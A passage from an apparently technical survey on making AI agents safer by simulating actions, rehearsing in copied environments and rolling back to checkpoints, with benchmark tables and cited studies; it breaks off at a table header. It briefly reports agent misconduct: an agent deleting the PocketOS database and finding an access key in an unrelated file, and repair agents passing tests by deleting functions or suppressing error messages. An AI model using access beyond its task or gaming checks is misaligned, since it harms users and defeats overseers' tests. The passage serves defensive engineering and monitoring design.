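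To predict the result of a refund request, the simulator could read the order, then the payment it refers to, then any earlier refunds. It can make up to six reads per prediction, using only tools that cannot change data. It can also run short Python programs to compute a new balance or an edited document instead of writing it from memory. Simulated actions don't change the live system, so the simulator has to keep track of what they would have changed. For example, if the agent cancels an order at simulated step 3, a read at step 5 still shows the order as active.

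Choosing each read based on the result of the last can greatly reduce the number of reads needed. Suppose the decisive record lies at the end of a chain of D look-ups, and each look-up could point to any of K records. Following the chain takes D + 1 reads. A simulator that must choose all M reads in advance has at most an M/K^D chance of finding the record. With K = 10 and D = 3, following the chain takes 4 reads, while choosing in advance takes at least 900 for a 90% chance. Li and colleagues also tested this with a limit of six reads for both methods, and choosing reads one at a time did better in every comparison. But in seven of the eight groups of tasks, two quite different models improved by exactly the same number of tasks. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so somebody should repeat the comparison before relying on the size of the improvement.

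In the main experiment, the agent planned a whole task N times against simulated results. The same model then scored the N plans, and the software carried out only the highest-scoring one for real. The tests were τ-bench (customer service), AppWorld (everyday apps) and OfficeBench (documents, spreadsheets and email). Averaged over three models, the real success rate rose from 48.2% with one plan to 67.0% with the best of sixteen. With a simulator that predicted everything from one fixed prompt, it rose only from 13.2% to 22.8%.

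The fixed-prompt simulator is a weak baseline. In all six of the paper's printed examples, the action to be predicted only read data, such as by listing a folder, and the fixed prompt did not contain that data. An agent could have run those actions for real, unless an earlier simulated step had changed the result. A comparison with an ordinary run, in which the agent sees real results as it works, is more useful to a builder.

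| Model and test | One ordinary run | One simulated plan | Best of 16 simulated plans | Same, with four predictions per step | Best of 16 real runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, τ-bench | 64.0% | 52.4% | 78.7% | 89.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4, AppWorld | 72.0% | 52.3% | 65.3% | 77.8% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.4, OfficeBench | 47.7% | 44.3% | 52.7% | 59.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, τ-bench | 67.7% | 64.0% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 81.1% |
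| Qwen3.5-35B, AppWorld | 33.2% | 24.6% | 45.3% | 69.4% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, OfficeBench | 52.3% | 46.7% | 61.7% | 66.7% | 69.3% |

A single simulated plan did worse than an ordinary run in all six rows, because the agent had chosen its later actions in response to predicted results that were partly wrong. Selecting among sixteen plans did better than an ordinary run in five rows. The exception was GPT-5.4 on AppWorld, where the agent would have done better to act without simulating first. Combining four predictions at every step helped in all six rows and brought success to within 1 to 16 points of the best of sixteen real runs, which are possible only with copies of the environment.

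AppWorld was the hardest of the three to simulate. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B's single predictions matched what the real system returned 82.2% of the time on OfficeBench and 41.1% on AppWorld. Some of the mismatches were harmless. For example, one prediction listed all sixteen of a user's payments with the correct amounts but in a different order.

The selected plan goes to the live system all at once, which gives up the main advantage of model predictive control. A builder can recover that advantage by having the software commit one action at a time and compare each real result with the predicted one. If the two differ in a way that matters, the agent stops and plans again from the real state, ideally before it reaches the payment.

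On OfficeBench, the method used about as many tokens as other simulators or fewer, because it ran each prediction in a separate model call that returned only the result. Keeping all the retrieved material in one conversation took about nine times as many tokens. The method can still put a heavy load on the live system. For a twelve-step task, sixteen plans with four predictions per step and six reads per prediction could require up to 4,608 reads before the agent does anything.

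### Training a simulator on rare failures

Most tool calls succeed, so a simulator that always predicts success will usually be right. It will also be useless for avoiding failures. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARTIS*, trained a simulator to predict failures in particular. They collected about 50,000 real tool calls with their results, including calls written on purpose to trigger unusual errors. They then chose training examples with a weight of

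weight of an example ∝ 1 / (how often that tool gave that type of result).

If a tool succeeded 980 times, returned "account not found" 15 times and "limit exceeded" 5 times, each of the three results would make up a third of the training examples for that tool.

The agent makes up to five simulated attempts at a task and criticises each one before starting the next. It then condenses the lessons into one recommendation, adds that to its prompt, and carries out the task once in the real environment. Unlike a fixed plan, the recommendation lets the agent respond to real results. The table shows the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B on 200 multi-step tasks from BFCL-v3.

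| Simulator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (acting directly) | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 25.5% |
| Trained on ordinary examples | 27.0% |
| Trained with extra weight on failures | 29.5% |
| Perfect (the real environment, reset after each attempt) | 30.5% |

The increase from 27.0% to 29.5% is only five tasks. In an earlier test without the final recommendation, using an untrained simulator was less accurate than acting directly, however many attempts the agent made. With the extra weight on failures, the average similarity between predicted and real results rose only from 97.7% to 98.2%, so a builder who looked only at that average would have missed any improvement on rare cases.

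Even with a perfect simulator, about seven tasks in ten remained unsolved, since the agent also has to recognise a good attempt. Weaker models could not do this, and Llama 3.1 8B's success rate fell from 11.0% without simulation to 6.0% with it, and to 6.5% when the simulator was perfect. On single-step tasks, simulation helped only marginally and sometimes hurt. With five attempts, Qwen3-8B also used about 34 times as many output tokens as it did when acting directly.

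Zeng and colleagues call their simulator "risk-aware", but the only failures it learns are those that tools report as errors. It treats all successful calls as one type of result. A payment to the wrong customer is a successful call, and so was the deletion of the PocketOS database. To teach a simulator about such harm, a builder would have to label the successful calls that had bad effects and give them extra weight too.

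### Using predictions to block actions

Some systems use the world model to predict directly whether an action will break a safety rule, now or later. *SafePred* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tidies up a computer by clearing its logs. This causes no problem at the time, but a later audit has no records to examine.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had no predictions of what an action would do, agents that could ignore the predictions, and agents whose actions could be blocked by a prediction until they revised them. In digital office work, optional predictions lowered the safety score for two of the four models. Blocking raised the score for all four, by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but two of the models completed noticeably fewer tasks. In simulated household tasks, blocking increased the share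 of tasks completed safely for one model and reduced it for three. Blocking used 6.3 times as many tokens in the office tasks and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

The predictions often missed the risky cases despite high overall accuracy. If 2% of actions are harmful, a simulator that labels every action safe is 98% accurate. Recall, the share of harmful actions that the simulator flags, is the figure to measure. Zhao and colleagues found that predictions of risk became less reliable further into the future.

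They also corrupted the predictions on purpose, and some of the safety gain remained, so part of the benefit must come from making the agent stop and reconsider, whatever the prediction contains. A builder can test this by giving the agent predictions that belong to other actions. If safety improves just as much, a "check this again" prompt, which takes little compute, would work as well.

### Simulated futures for robots

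A robot can't undo dropping a glass, so robotics researchers also try out actions in simulation. Some robot models produce a set of movements together with a short video of the expected result. The movements don't always produce the result shown in the video. In one case, the video showed a banana staying beside the gripper, but the real movement pushed it away.

Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026) use that mismatch to select actions in *Seeing Through the Illusion*. A separately trained model infers which movements would produce the predicted video. The software compares these with the movements the robot is about to make, and also scores how smooth the movements are and how much progress the video shows. Choosing the best of four candidates this way raised the number of successes from 3 to 12 in 50 attempts on one benchmark, and the success rate from 75.1% to 78.3% over 2,000 attempts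 on another. The runs took about three and a half times as long.

The number of candidates compared also matters. *ParallelWorld* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts images of what several possible actions would lead to, carries out only the first action of the best sequence, and then looks again. In a test with 30 attempts per method, acting directly succeeded 7 times, always comparing two candidates 3 times, and always comparing four 11 times. Considering more candidates only when the choice was unclear succeeded 22 times, but took about six times as long as acting directly. The predicted images could still look right when the grasp failed, because images don't show friction or force.

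In *D-World* (2026), the planner can test a candidate action in several simulations with slightly different physical settings. If the results differ, the robot can first make a harmless movement that reveals which setting is correct. Similarly, if simulations of a payment predict different results, a software agent could read another record before making the payment.

### How a simulator misleads an agent

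A simulator can fail to predict the harm an action would do. If its data contains a thousand successful folder deletions and no disastrous ones, it will predict another success, and repeating the prediction will not change that. Missing data can also produce predictions that lead an agent to cause harm. The fixed-prompt simulator that Li and colleagues tested had no record of a user's payments, so it predicted that the user had spent nothing, when the real total was $1,029. An agent that relied on such a prediction could pay the same bill twice.

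When one model proposes, simulates and scores actions, the same error can also affect all three steps. In the refund example, the payment service would return "success" for either the right or the wrong refund, so even a perfect prediction of its response would not help choose between them. The scorer has to know which refund the policy allows, and in the 5% of cases where the model misreads the policy, it is likely to misread it again when scoring. Simulation could still catch a refund that somebody else has already paid. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) pairs the agent with a separate predictor trained on real results, which avoids some shared mistakes about what an action does but would not correct a mistake about what the customer is owed.

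Li and colleagues assume that reads are harmless. Many are, but opening a message can mark it as read, a large query can slow a busy database, and some lenders' credit checks are recorded on the applicant's file. Reading can also give an agent something dangerous, as when the PocketOS agent found an access key in an unrelated file. The builder should list each permitted read, ensure that none of them can return passwords or keys, and limit how many the simulator can make per minute.

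The last problem is that the action with the highest score tends to be overrated, since a score can be high because the action is good or because the simulator has overestimated it. Suppose sixteen candidates are equally good, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be too high by about 1.8 on average, compared with 1.0 for four candidates. Averaging several predictions per candidate reduces the random part of these errors but not any bias towards a particular kind of action.

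This can make extra candidates dangerous. Suppose 10% of proposed actions are harmful shortcuts, and the simulator recognises four in five of them. The other fifth, 2% of all proposals, look like the quickest way to finish and always get the top score. With N candidates,

chance of carrying out a harmful action = 1 − 0.98^N.

The agent takes a harmful action 2% of the time with one candidate, 8% with four and 28% with sixteen. With six or more candidates, it causes harm more often than if it acted on its first idea without simulation, which is harmful 10% of the time. Real shortcuts won't always be chosen, and task success in the experiments above mostly rose with more candidates. But those experiments counted completed tasks, and a rare harmful action would barely have changed the totals.

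To find these problems, the software has to store every prediction with the reads it was based on, the scores of all the candidates, and the actual result of the action it carried out.

| Problem | What the logs contain |
|---|---|
| The simulator leaves out a harmful result | Nearly every prediction is a success, while runs in a test system return errors or change records that no prediction mentioned |
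| The simulator invents missing data | Predictions of an empty list, a zero total or a missing file, with no successful read before them |
| Proposer, simulator and scorer share an error | Predictions match the real tool results and scores are high, but the outcome is wrong, often with the same misreading in all three texts |
| A read has side effects | Message flags, charges or response times change while the agent is only simulating, or the simulator opens records unrelated to the task |
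| Selection favours the simulator's mistakes | The chosen actions' predicted success rate is higher than their real one, and the gap widens as the number of candidates grows |

A builder can check for the last pattern by running the same tasks in a test system with one, four and sixteen candidate actions. If predicted success climbs from 80% to 95% while real success stays at 75%, the extra candidates are only leading the agent to choose actions that the simulator overrates.

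## Rehearsing the task in a copy of the environment

Suppose an agent has to convert an online shop's database from storing prices in dollars to storing them in cents, which means rewriting 200,000 orders. A mistake could overcharge customers before anyone notices. If the builder can copy the database, the agent can run its commands on the copy and see what they actually do, whereas a world model can only predict the result.

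The software makes several copies of the environment in the same state, and the agent attempts the whole task in each. The software then compares the finished attempts by taking a vote, running tests or using a judge, usually another model call. It commits one result to the original environment and deletes the copies.

Rehearsing in copies makes ordinary ensembling possible again for everything inside them, because the software can discard every attempt but one. It also protects against early errors that a vote on the next action misses, because the agent repeats the early steps in every copy. Suppose a task has twelve steps, each with an independent 2% chance that the agent ruins the task. A single attempt succeeds 78% of the time (0.98¹²), while there is a 93% chance that at least three of five attempts succeed. Rehearsal does not remove mistakes that the agent makes every time.

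The software should count votes by comparing the final states rather than the commands, since two migrations can use different commands and leave identical tables. Attempts at writing a program rarely match exactly, so coding agents mostly rely on tests or a judge instead.

### Calls that leave the copy

The copy does not include the payment company's computers, so an agent that calls the live payment service from five copies can pay five refunds. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a report of its changes to a local file. Discarding the agent's local copy would remove the report but leave the changes in the database. Open connections also cause problems. *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that a restored copy may contain a login token that the remote computer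 no longer accepts.

A builder can block the copies' network access, or connect them to a test version of each outside service with keys that don't work on the live one. Wang and Zheng (2026) suggest a third option in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, which is to hold all outgoing requests until one copy commits, then discard the requests from the others. Their software does not yet offer this. As with any delayed output, it works only when the agent can continue without a reply to the request. The builder also has to switch off scheduled programs in the copies, which might otherwise email every customer a second invoice.

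The refund agent's only lasting action is a call to an outside service, so rehearsal amounts to repeating the first eleven steps and voting on the refund. Rehearsal is more useful when the work stays on machines the builder controls, such as when an agent changes code, settings or a database.

### Copy-on-write branches

Copying a whole disk for every attempt would be slow, so BranchFS, Wang and Zheng's file system, uses copy-on-write. A new branch starts empty, and the agent reads files from the original. When the agent first changes a file, BranchFS copies that file into the branch and makes the change there. When the agent deletes a file, BranchFS adds a marker that hides the original.

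In BranchFS, the original is read-only while branches exist. When the first branch commits, BranchFS applies that branch's deletions and changed files to the original and marks the other branches as stale, so they can no longer commit.

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Create a branch of 100 to 10,000 files | 0.3 milliseconds |
| Commit 1 KB of changes | 0.3 milliseconds |
| Commit 1 MB of changes | 2.1 milliseconds |
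| Discard 1 MB of changes | 0.9 milliseconds |

These times are negligible next to a model call, which takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. Files are read at 19% of the usual speed in the standard mode and 82% in a faster one. The measurements cover only files because Wang and Zheng have designed but not yet built the part that would isolate running programs. Some links lead to files outside the branch, so an agent that writes through one of them could change a real file.

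First-commit-wins works well when a reliable test decides whether an attempt may commit, but with a weak test it favours whichever attempt finishes first. Wang and Zheng's software can also wait for all the attempts and commit the one with the highest score.

### Copying running programs and databases

Copying files is often not enough. *Returning to Development States* (2026) notes that an agent's progress can also be in a database, an installed package or a running service, which lighter methods of copying miss. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), an agent without live copies has to restart a tool from saved files for every alternative, so it either tries fewer alternatives or uses much more time and memory.

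Xu and colleagues timed six tools for saving and restoring an environment.

| Tool | What it copies | 2 GB of changed memory | 2 GB of changed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIU | Memory of running programs | 1.4 seconds | Not copied |
| Docker | Files | Not copied | 6.9 seconds |
| Podman | Files | Not copied | 12.9 seconds |
| Podman with CRIU | Both | 18.2 seconds | 26.6 seconds |
| checkpoint-lite (the team's prototype) | Both | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds |

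The sixth tool, Amazon's virtual machine snapshots, took 353 seconds even with no changes to copy. Xu and colleagues consider all of these tools too slow for an agent that branches at every step. But a delay of a few seconds matters little to an agent that makes five complete attempts of twenty minutes each.

Databases are harder to fork in large numbers. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, built a benchmark in which simulated agents repeatedly branch a database, change the branch and run queries on it. None of the five systems they tested (Neon, Xata, Tiger, Dolt and PostgreSQL) completed it. In the systems designed for branching, reading data became 5 to 4,000 times slower, depending on the number of branches and how many were in use at once. The systems designed for fast queries took 25 to 1,500 times longer to create a branch. In a search of 1,000 steps,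 Neon completed 3% before reaching its limit on simultaneous branches, and a version of Dolt completed 17% in two hours.

Few builders need a thousand branches, though. Even 3% of that search is about 30 steps, so these results don't rule out rehearsing a migration in five or ten copies. Builders should measure how long their own database takes to create that many copies and how fast it runs with all of them open.

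The copies also have to include all the parts of the environment that work together. Ang and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses a Python program to try different table layouts in a database. If the software copies only the database, the Python program still has the old layout in memory. If it copies only the Python program, every attempt changes the same database.

### Tree search by resetting and replaying

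Before fast forking was available, researchers returned to an earlier state by resetting the environment and repeating the actions that had led there. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) used this method on simulated websites in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*. At each page, the agent proposed up to five actions, GPT-4o scored the resulting pages, and the agent continued from the most promising one. The browser's back button was not enough for returning to earlier pages because it could lose text the agent had typed.

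Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. On a sample of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, Koh and colleagues also compared search with choosing among complete attempts.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 24.5% |
| Best of about seven complete attempts | 30.0% |
| Search, exploring up to 5 pages before acting | 32.0% |
| Search, exploring up to 20 pages before acting | 37.0% |
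| The same, with perfect scoring | 43.5% |

Running more complete attempts stopped helping after about seven. Search did better, probably because it could abandon a bad course early, but exploring 20 pages can take up to 20 times as many model calls. Judging by the last row, a better scorer would probably have helped about as much as exploring 20 pages instead of 5.

Replaying actions after a reset works only if the reset is complete. If an order survives the reset, replaying the actions places it a second time. Koh and colleagues warn that on real websites the search must exclude destructive actions, such as placing an order, and suggest training a classifier to recognise them. They add that excluding these actions is harder when the search uses complete attempts, because each attempt has to finish before it can be scored. An attempt can safely run to the end in an isolated copy.

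### What several complete coding attempts gain

The best evidence on combining whole attempts comes from programming, where environments are easy to copy. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted each task 16 times in separate containers, isolated environments with their own files and software. The model summarised every attempt, then compared the summaries in a tournament, with eight votes per pair, until four remained. After reading those four summaries, the agent made 16 new attempts in fresh containers, and a second tournament selected the final one. The model judged the attempts without access to the tests that decided the final score.

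| Model | SWE-bench Verified: one attempt | After both rounds | Terminal-Bench: one attempt | After both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 77.6% | 47.0% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 76.6% | 52.5% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.4% | 75.6% | 40.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | 76.0% | 37.9% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5 | 61.4% | 69.8% | 31.3% | 38.6% |

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, and Terminal-Bench consists of tasks on a computer's command line. Most of the gain came from choosing among the first 16 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 73.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 54.6% on Terminal-Bench after one tournament, and the second round added about two points on each. The full method takes 32 attempts and 216 votes per task, although the second-round attempts were much shorter.

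The second round also made the attempts more alike. The number of SWE-bench tasks on which all 16 of Claude Opus 4.5's attempts succeeded rose from 209 to 350 out of 500, but the number on which all 16 failed rose too. New attempts succeeded 99.2% of the time when all four summaries came from successful attempts, and 0.1% of the time when none did. The tasks with no successful summaries were harder to begin with, which explains part of the difference. Still, attempts based on the same summaries are no longer independent, so their agreement is not strong evidence that they are right.

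Gains can be much smaller with fewer attempts. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar tournament among three attempts, which added 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.4 on the harder SWE-bench Pro and 1.9 on a multilingual version.

The checker matters as much as the number of attempts. Stanford Scaling Intelligence, a research group, found that the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt often grows steadily each time the number of attempts doubles. But the software still has to identify the successful attempt. In *SWE-World* (2026), a checker that predicted test results raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2% by choosing the best of eight attempts. Two other checkers reached only 59.4% and 59.6%.

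*PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a competition in which AI systems found and repaired security flaws without human help. The team's system combines five agents with different designs. In a test on 92 flaws, the team ran each agent five times. The two best agents each repaired 84 flaws at least once, and all five agents together repaired 87. Using all five therefore added three repairs but took 25 runs instead of five. Running any one agent more than about five times repaired few additional flaws.

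Those figures count repairs that stopped the crash and passed the available tests. In the competition, the organisers accepted only 31 of the system's 42 repairs. They had planted some of the flaws themselves, and 27 of the 28 repairs to those were correct, compared with 4 of the other 14. The PatchIsland team attributes the 10 wrong repairs to other flaws to a lack of tests of what the software should do. One wrong repair suppressed the error message and left the flaw in place. The system submits the first repair that passes, and some agents quickly produced bad ones, for example by deleting the faulty function. The team therefore gave priority to agents that were more often right.

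A short calculation shows why weak tests are dangerous. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and suppose the tests pass every right attempt and a share f of the wrong ones. Then

chance that the first attempt to pass is right = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If an attempt is right with probability p = 0.6, right attempts always pass the tests, and wrong ones pass with probability f = 0.1, then an attempt that passes has a 94% chance of being right. Making more attempts raises the chance that one passes but doesn't change the 94%. More attempts do harm on a task that the agent always gets wrong, just as extra candidates do when a simulator misses some harmful actions. If the tests' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one wrong attempt passes on such a task rises from 10% with one attempt to 81% with sixteen.

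Several attempts need not cost several times as much as one, because an agent can reuse parts of earlier attempts. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reports that this saved up to 17.4% and slightly improved results. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes tests of four agent systems in which working longer kept improving the result, but beyond a certain point, using the tokens for a new independent attempt improved it more.

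### When the original changes during the rehearsal

A copy goes out of date as soon as somebody changes the original. Suppose the software forks the shop's database at 2:00 pm, and by 2:40 the agent has a migration that works on the copy. Meanwhile, staff have corrected the prices of 40 old orders, and customers have placed 300 new ones, including the shop's first orders in yen. The migration should leave the yen prices unchanged, because yen prices have no cents.

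Wang and Zheng prevent this problem by making the original read-only, but a shop can't stop taking orders every time an agent rehearses. It also can't replace the live database with the copy, because that would erase everything recorded since 2:00.

Alternatively, the software can merge the results by working out which entries the agent changed in the copy and making the same changes in the live database. It detects a conflict in the 40 corrected orders, because both the staff and the agent changed them. But the new orders were not in the copy, so the software leaves their prices in dollars without detecting a conflict. Any program that now expects cents will read a $40 order as 40 cents.

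The software can instead replay the winning commands on the live database. A command that multiplies every price by 100 handles the new dollar orders and the corrected prices properly, but it also turns an order of ¥4,000 into one of ¥400,000. Replay also depends on how the agent wrote its commands, because one that sets the price of a particular order to 4,000 overwrites any correction staff have made since. The software must leave out the agent's failed experiments and run the commands only once, because a second run would multiply the prices by 100 again.

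Replay is safer if the software first checks the facts the migration relies on, which here are that all prices are in dollars and that nobody has already converted them. The check would find the yen orders, and the agent would rehearse again on a new copy.

| Method | New dollar orders | Corrected prices | Yen orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the database with the copy | Lost | Corrections lost | Lost |
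| Merge the results | Wrongly left in dollars | Conflict for someone to resolve | Correct |
| Replay the commands | Correct | Correct | 100 times too high |
| Check preconditions, then replay | Unchanged until a new rehearsal | Unchanged until a new rehearsal | Unchanged until a new rehearsal |

The check and the migration have to run as one transaction, a group of commands that takes effect completely or not at all. The database should block other changes to the orders until the transaction ends, or a yen order could arrive just after the check. The software can also repeat the rehearsal's tests inside the transaction and cancel the transaction if any fail.

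It is harder to decide which changes should stop the migration. If relevant changes arrive at random, on average λ times an hour, then

chance that a copy t hours old is still valid = e^(−λt).

If any changed order invalidates the copy, the shop's 340 changes in forty minutes leave practically no chance that the copy is still valid, and the migration never runs. If only a new currency or a new table layout invalidates it, and one of these occurs once a day on average, a forty-minute-old copy is still valid 97% of the time. Running sixteen forty-minute attempts one after another would take almost 11 hours and lower that figure to 64%, so it is better to run them in parallel.

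A narrow check covers only the assumptions somebody thought to list. An agent that never considered other currencies probably won't list the assumption that every price is in the same one, so a person who knows the database should review the list. The software can also automatically compare the table's layout with the copy's. This comparison would have stopped the migration if the shop had added a currency column when it began accepting yen.

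## Saving the state and rolling back

Rehearsing a task in five copies means doing the work five times. An agent can instead work in a single environment, save checkpoints, and return to one when something goes wrong. Suppose the agent that converts the shop's prices to cents spends an hour updating the programs that read those prices, then runs a command that scrambles the order table. If it returns to a checkpoint from just before that command, it restores the table and keeps the hour's work.

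### What a checkpoint has to hold

Restoring only part of the state can do more harm than restoring nothing. If the software restores the agent's conversation but not the database, the agent has no record of converting the prices and converts them a second time. If it restores the database but not the conversation, the agent assumes the conversion is finished and leaves the prices in dollars. A complete checkpoint has four parts:

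- the files the agent can change
- the memory of running programs
- the agent's context, meaning the instructions, actions and results that the model reads before each step
- the state of any outside service the agent has changed

Most tools save only part of the state. Guo and colleagues point out that agent frameworks such as LangChain save the conversation and task progress, while sandboxes such as E2B save files and running programs. Neither kind can restore an outside service.

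Their own system, Planarian, places a go-between in front of such services. When the agent changes a database, the go-between records the old values, runs the command and notes which rows it changed, all in one transaction. To roll back, Planarian applies compensating actions in reverse order, then restores the files and programs. It rejects any request it can't compensate for. So far, the go-between handles only database commands, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, which is rarely true in a busy shop.

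*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores the files in the agent's working folder to an earlier point, cuts the conversation back to the same point, and adds a short summary of what went wrong. To measure how much each part matters, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks and switched off one part at a time.

| What the system did after a failure | Tasks completed |
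|---|---|
| Carried on without any rollback | 62.2% |
| Restored files and conversation, and kept a summary | 87.8% |
| The same, but left the files as they were | 43.9% |
| The same, but left the conversation as it was | 65.9% |
| The same, but kept no summary | 51.2% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than an agent that never rolled back. AgentRewind itself is incomplete by the standard above, because it doesn't restore running programs or outside services.

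### When to save, and who decides to go back

The safest moment to save is between tool calls, when no command is half finished. Planarian waits for running commands to end, freezes the sandbox, and copies only what has changed since the last checkpoint. Much of this happens while the agent is waiting for the model's next reply. Saving after every call added 1% to the time taken on nine system-administration tasks and 3% on 50 database tasks. Saving a full copy each time added 20% on the administration tasks. Guo and colleagues measured these delays by replaying recorded runs, so they did not test whether rollback improved the agent's work.

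Returning to a checkpoint has a bigger downside than saving one, because the agent loses all the work it has done since. Rolling back may also be unnecessary. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined runs in which an agent had already recovered from one error without help. The agents also recovered from 56.8% of later errors in those runs, so rolling back at every error would have discarded a lot of sound work.

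A person, the surrounding software or the agent can decide to roll back. In AgentRewind, the agent decides, and it can ask for a list of checkpoints and choose one. In the system that Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, the agent can only request a rollback, and a separate model call, the reviewer, decides. The reviewer also inspects the run every four to eight steps, or sooner if the last inspection raised doubts. If it approves a rollback, another call picks the latest checkpoint where the obstacle is absent. In one run, the agent kept trying to open a spreadsheet with programs that were not installed, and never asked for help. A scheduled review led to a rollback, after which the agent read the file another way.

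Combining requests with scheduled reviews helped a little. On 271 simulated science tasks, the model DeepSeek-V3 had a success rate of 73.4% with requests alone, 74.5% with reviews at fixed intervals and 76.8% with both. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, a fixed schedule combined with requests did as well as the adjustable schedule.

Rolling back too readily may be worse than never rolling back. An older method, GA-Rollback, rolled back about three times per science task, compared with about once for the newer system. With DeepSeek-V3, GA-Rollback's average success rate across three sets of tasks was 47.7%, while an agent without any recovery method reached 62.9%.

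### Retrying until a checker accepts the result

Rollback lets the agent make attempts one after another, and the software keeps the first that passes a check. The gain comes entirely from the checker's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones. Errors don't average out as they do in a vote, because the software doesn't combine the attempts.

The earlier formula for weak tests assumed that they pass every right attempt, but a real checker also rejects some. Let p be the chance that an attempt is good, s the chance that the checker passes a good attempt, and a the chance that it passes a bad one. Each attempt is good and passes with probability ps, and is bad and passes with probability (1 − p)a. Otherwise the agent rolls back and tries again, which happens with probability r = 1 − ps − (1 − p)a. The accepted attempt can be the first, the second or any later one, so if the attempts are independent,

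share of accepted attempts that are good = ps(1 + r + r² + …) = ps/(1 − r) = ps/(ps + (1 − p)a).

The agent needs 1/(ps + (1 − p)a) attempts on average. With p = 0.8, s = 0.95 and a = 0.1, that is 1.28 attempts, and 97.4% of accepted attempts are good. Voting until one answer leads by three reaches 98.5% at the same p, but takes 4.8 samples on average.

| Chance an attempt is good (p) | Checker passes a good one (s) | Checker passes a bad one (a) | Accepted attempts that are good | Average attempts |
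|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 97.4% | 1.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 98.7% | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 95.2% | 2.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 80.0% | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 80.3% | 2.82 |

The odds that an accepted attempt is good are the original odds multiplied by s/a. A checker that passes good and bad attempts equally often therefore doesn't improve these odds, however many times the agent retries. Once s is 0.95, it can hardly rise further, but a can still fall from 0.1 to 0.01, so most of the possible improvement comes from catching more bad attempts. The last row of the table is a task on which a vote would usually fail if the wrong attempts agreed with each other. A good checker can still help on such a task because the right answer doesn't have to be the most common one.

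One way to lower a is to separate finding faults from confirming them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses one model call to propose errors in a solution and further calls to vote on whether each error is real. Searching the solution in finer detail caught more bad answers without exceeding a set limit on wrongly rejected good ones, but the gain eventually levelled off.

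### Why more retries stop helping

The formula assumes the same p for every task. In the refund example, p is 0.8 when the model has understood the policy and 0.1 in the 5% of cases where it has misread it. With the overall p of 0.765 and the same checker, the formula predicts that 3.1% of refunds go wrong. Calculating each kind of case separately gives 4.9%, because nearly half of the misread cases still end in a wrong refund. If the checker is the same model and misreads the policy in the same cases, so that it passes 95% of the wrong refunds and 10% of the right ones in those cases, the figure rises to 7.4%. All these checks must happen before the agent pays, because the payment cannot be rolled back.

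Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit in programming tests. A weaker model more often wrote wrong programs that passed incomplete tests than a stronger model did, and no number of retries could make up the difference. When they counted the harm from these wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

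On some tasks, every attempt fails. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), models attempted each arithmetic problem 32 times, across 320 combinations of model, operation, number base and number of digits. In 85 of these combinations, models failed some problems on all 32 attempts. This never happened with ordinary addition, but in base-7 multiplication an average of 40% of problems stayed unsolved.

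A retry can also suffer from the failure before it. If the failed attempt stays in the agent's context, the model may copy its mistakes. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives the first attempt a success rate of p₀ and every later one a lower rate, p₁, so that

chance of success within K attempts = p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K − 1)].

Yang fitted this formula to figures from the company Verdent, whose agent solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts at 76.1% each should have solved 98.6%. The formula matches the 81.2% if p₁ is 11.3%, a value Yang attributes to leaving the failed attempt in view.

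That explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish it, because a formula with one adjustable number will always match one observation. Two other agents in the same paper also fell far short of the prediction for independent attempts, although each of their retries started with a clean context. One solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in five, compared with a predicted 86.7%. The tasks that remain after a failure are harder than average, and this alone could account for Verdent's result. A builder can find out how much the old context matters by retrying the same failed tasks with and without it.

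### Three tests of rollback

The 82 tasks used to test AgentRewind come from MettleBench, a benchmark that Zhuang and colleagues built. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that the work doesn't meet. A run stops after five consecutive failures on the same requirement.

| Strategy after a failed check | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
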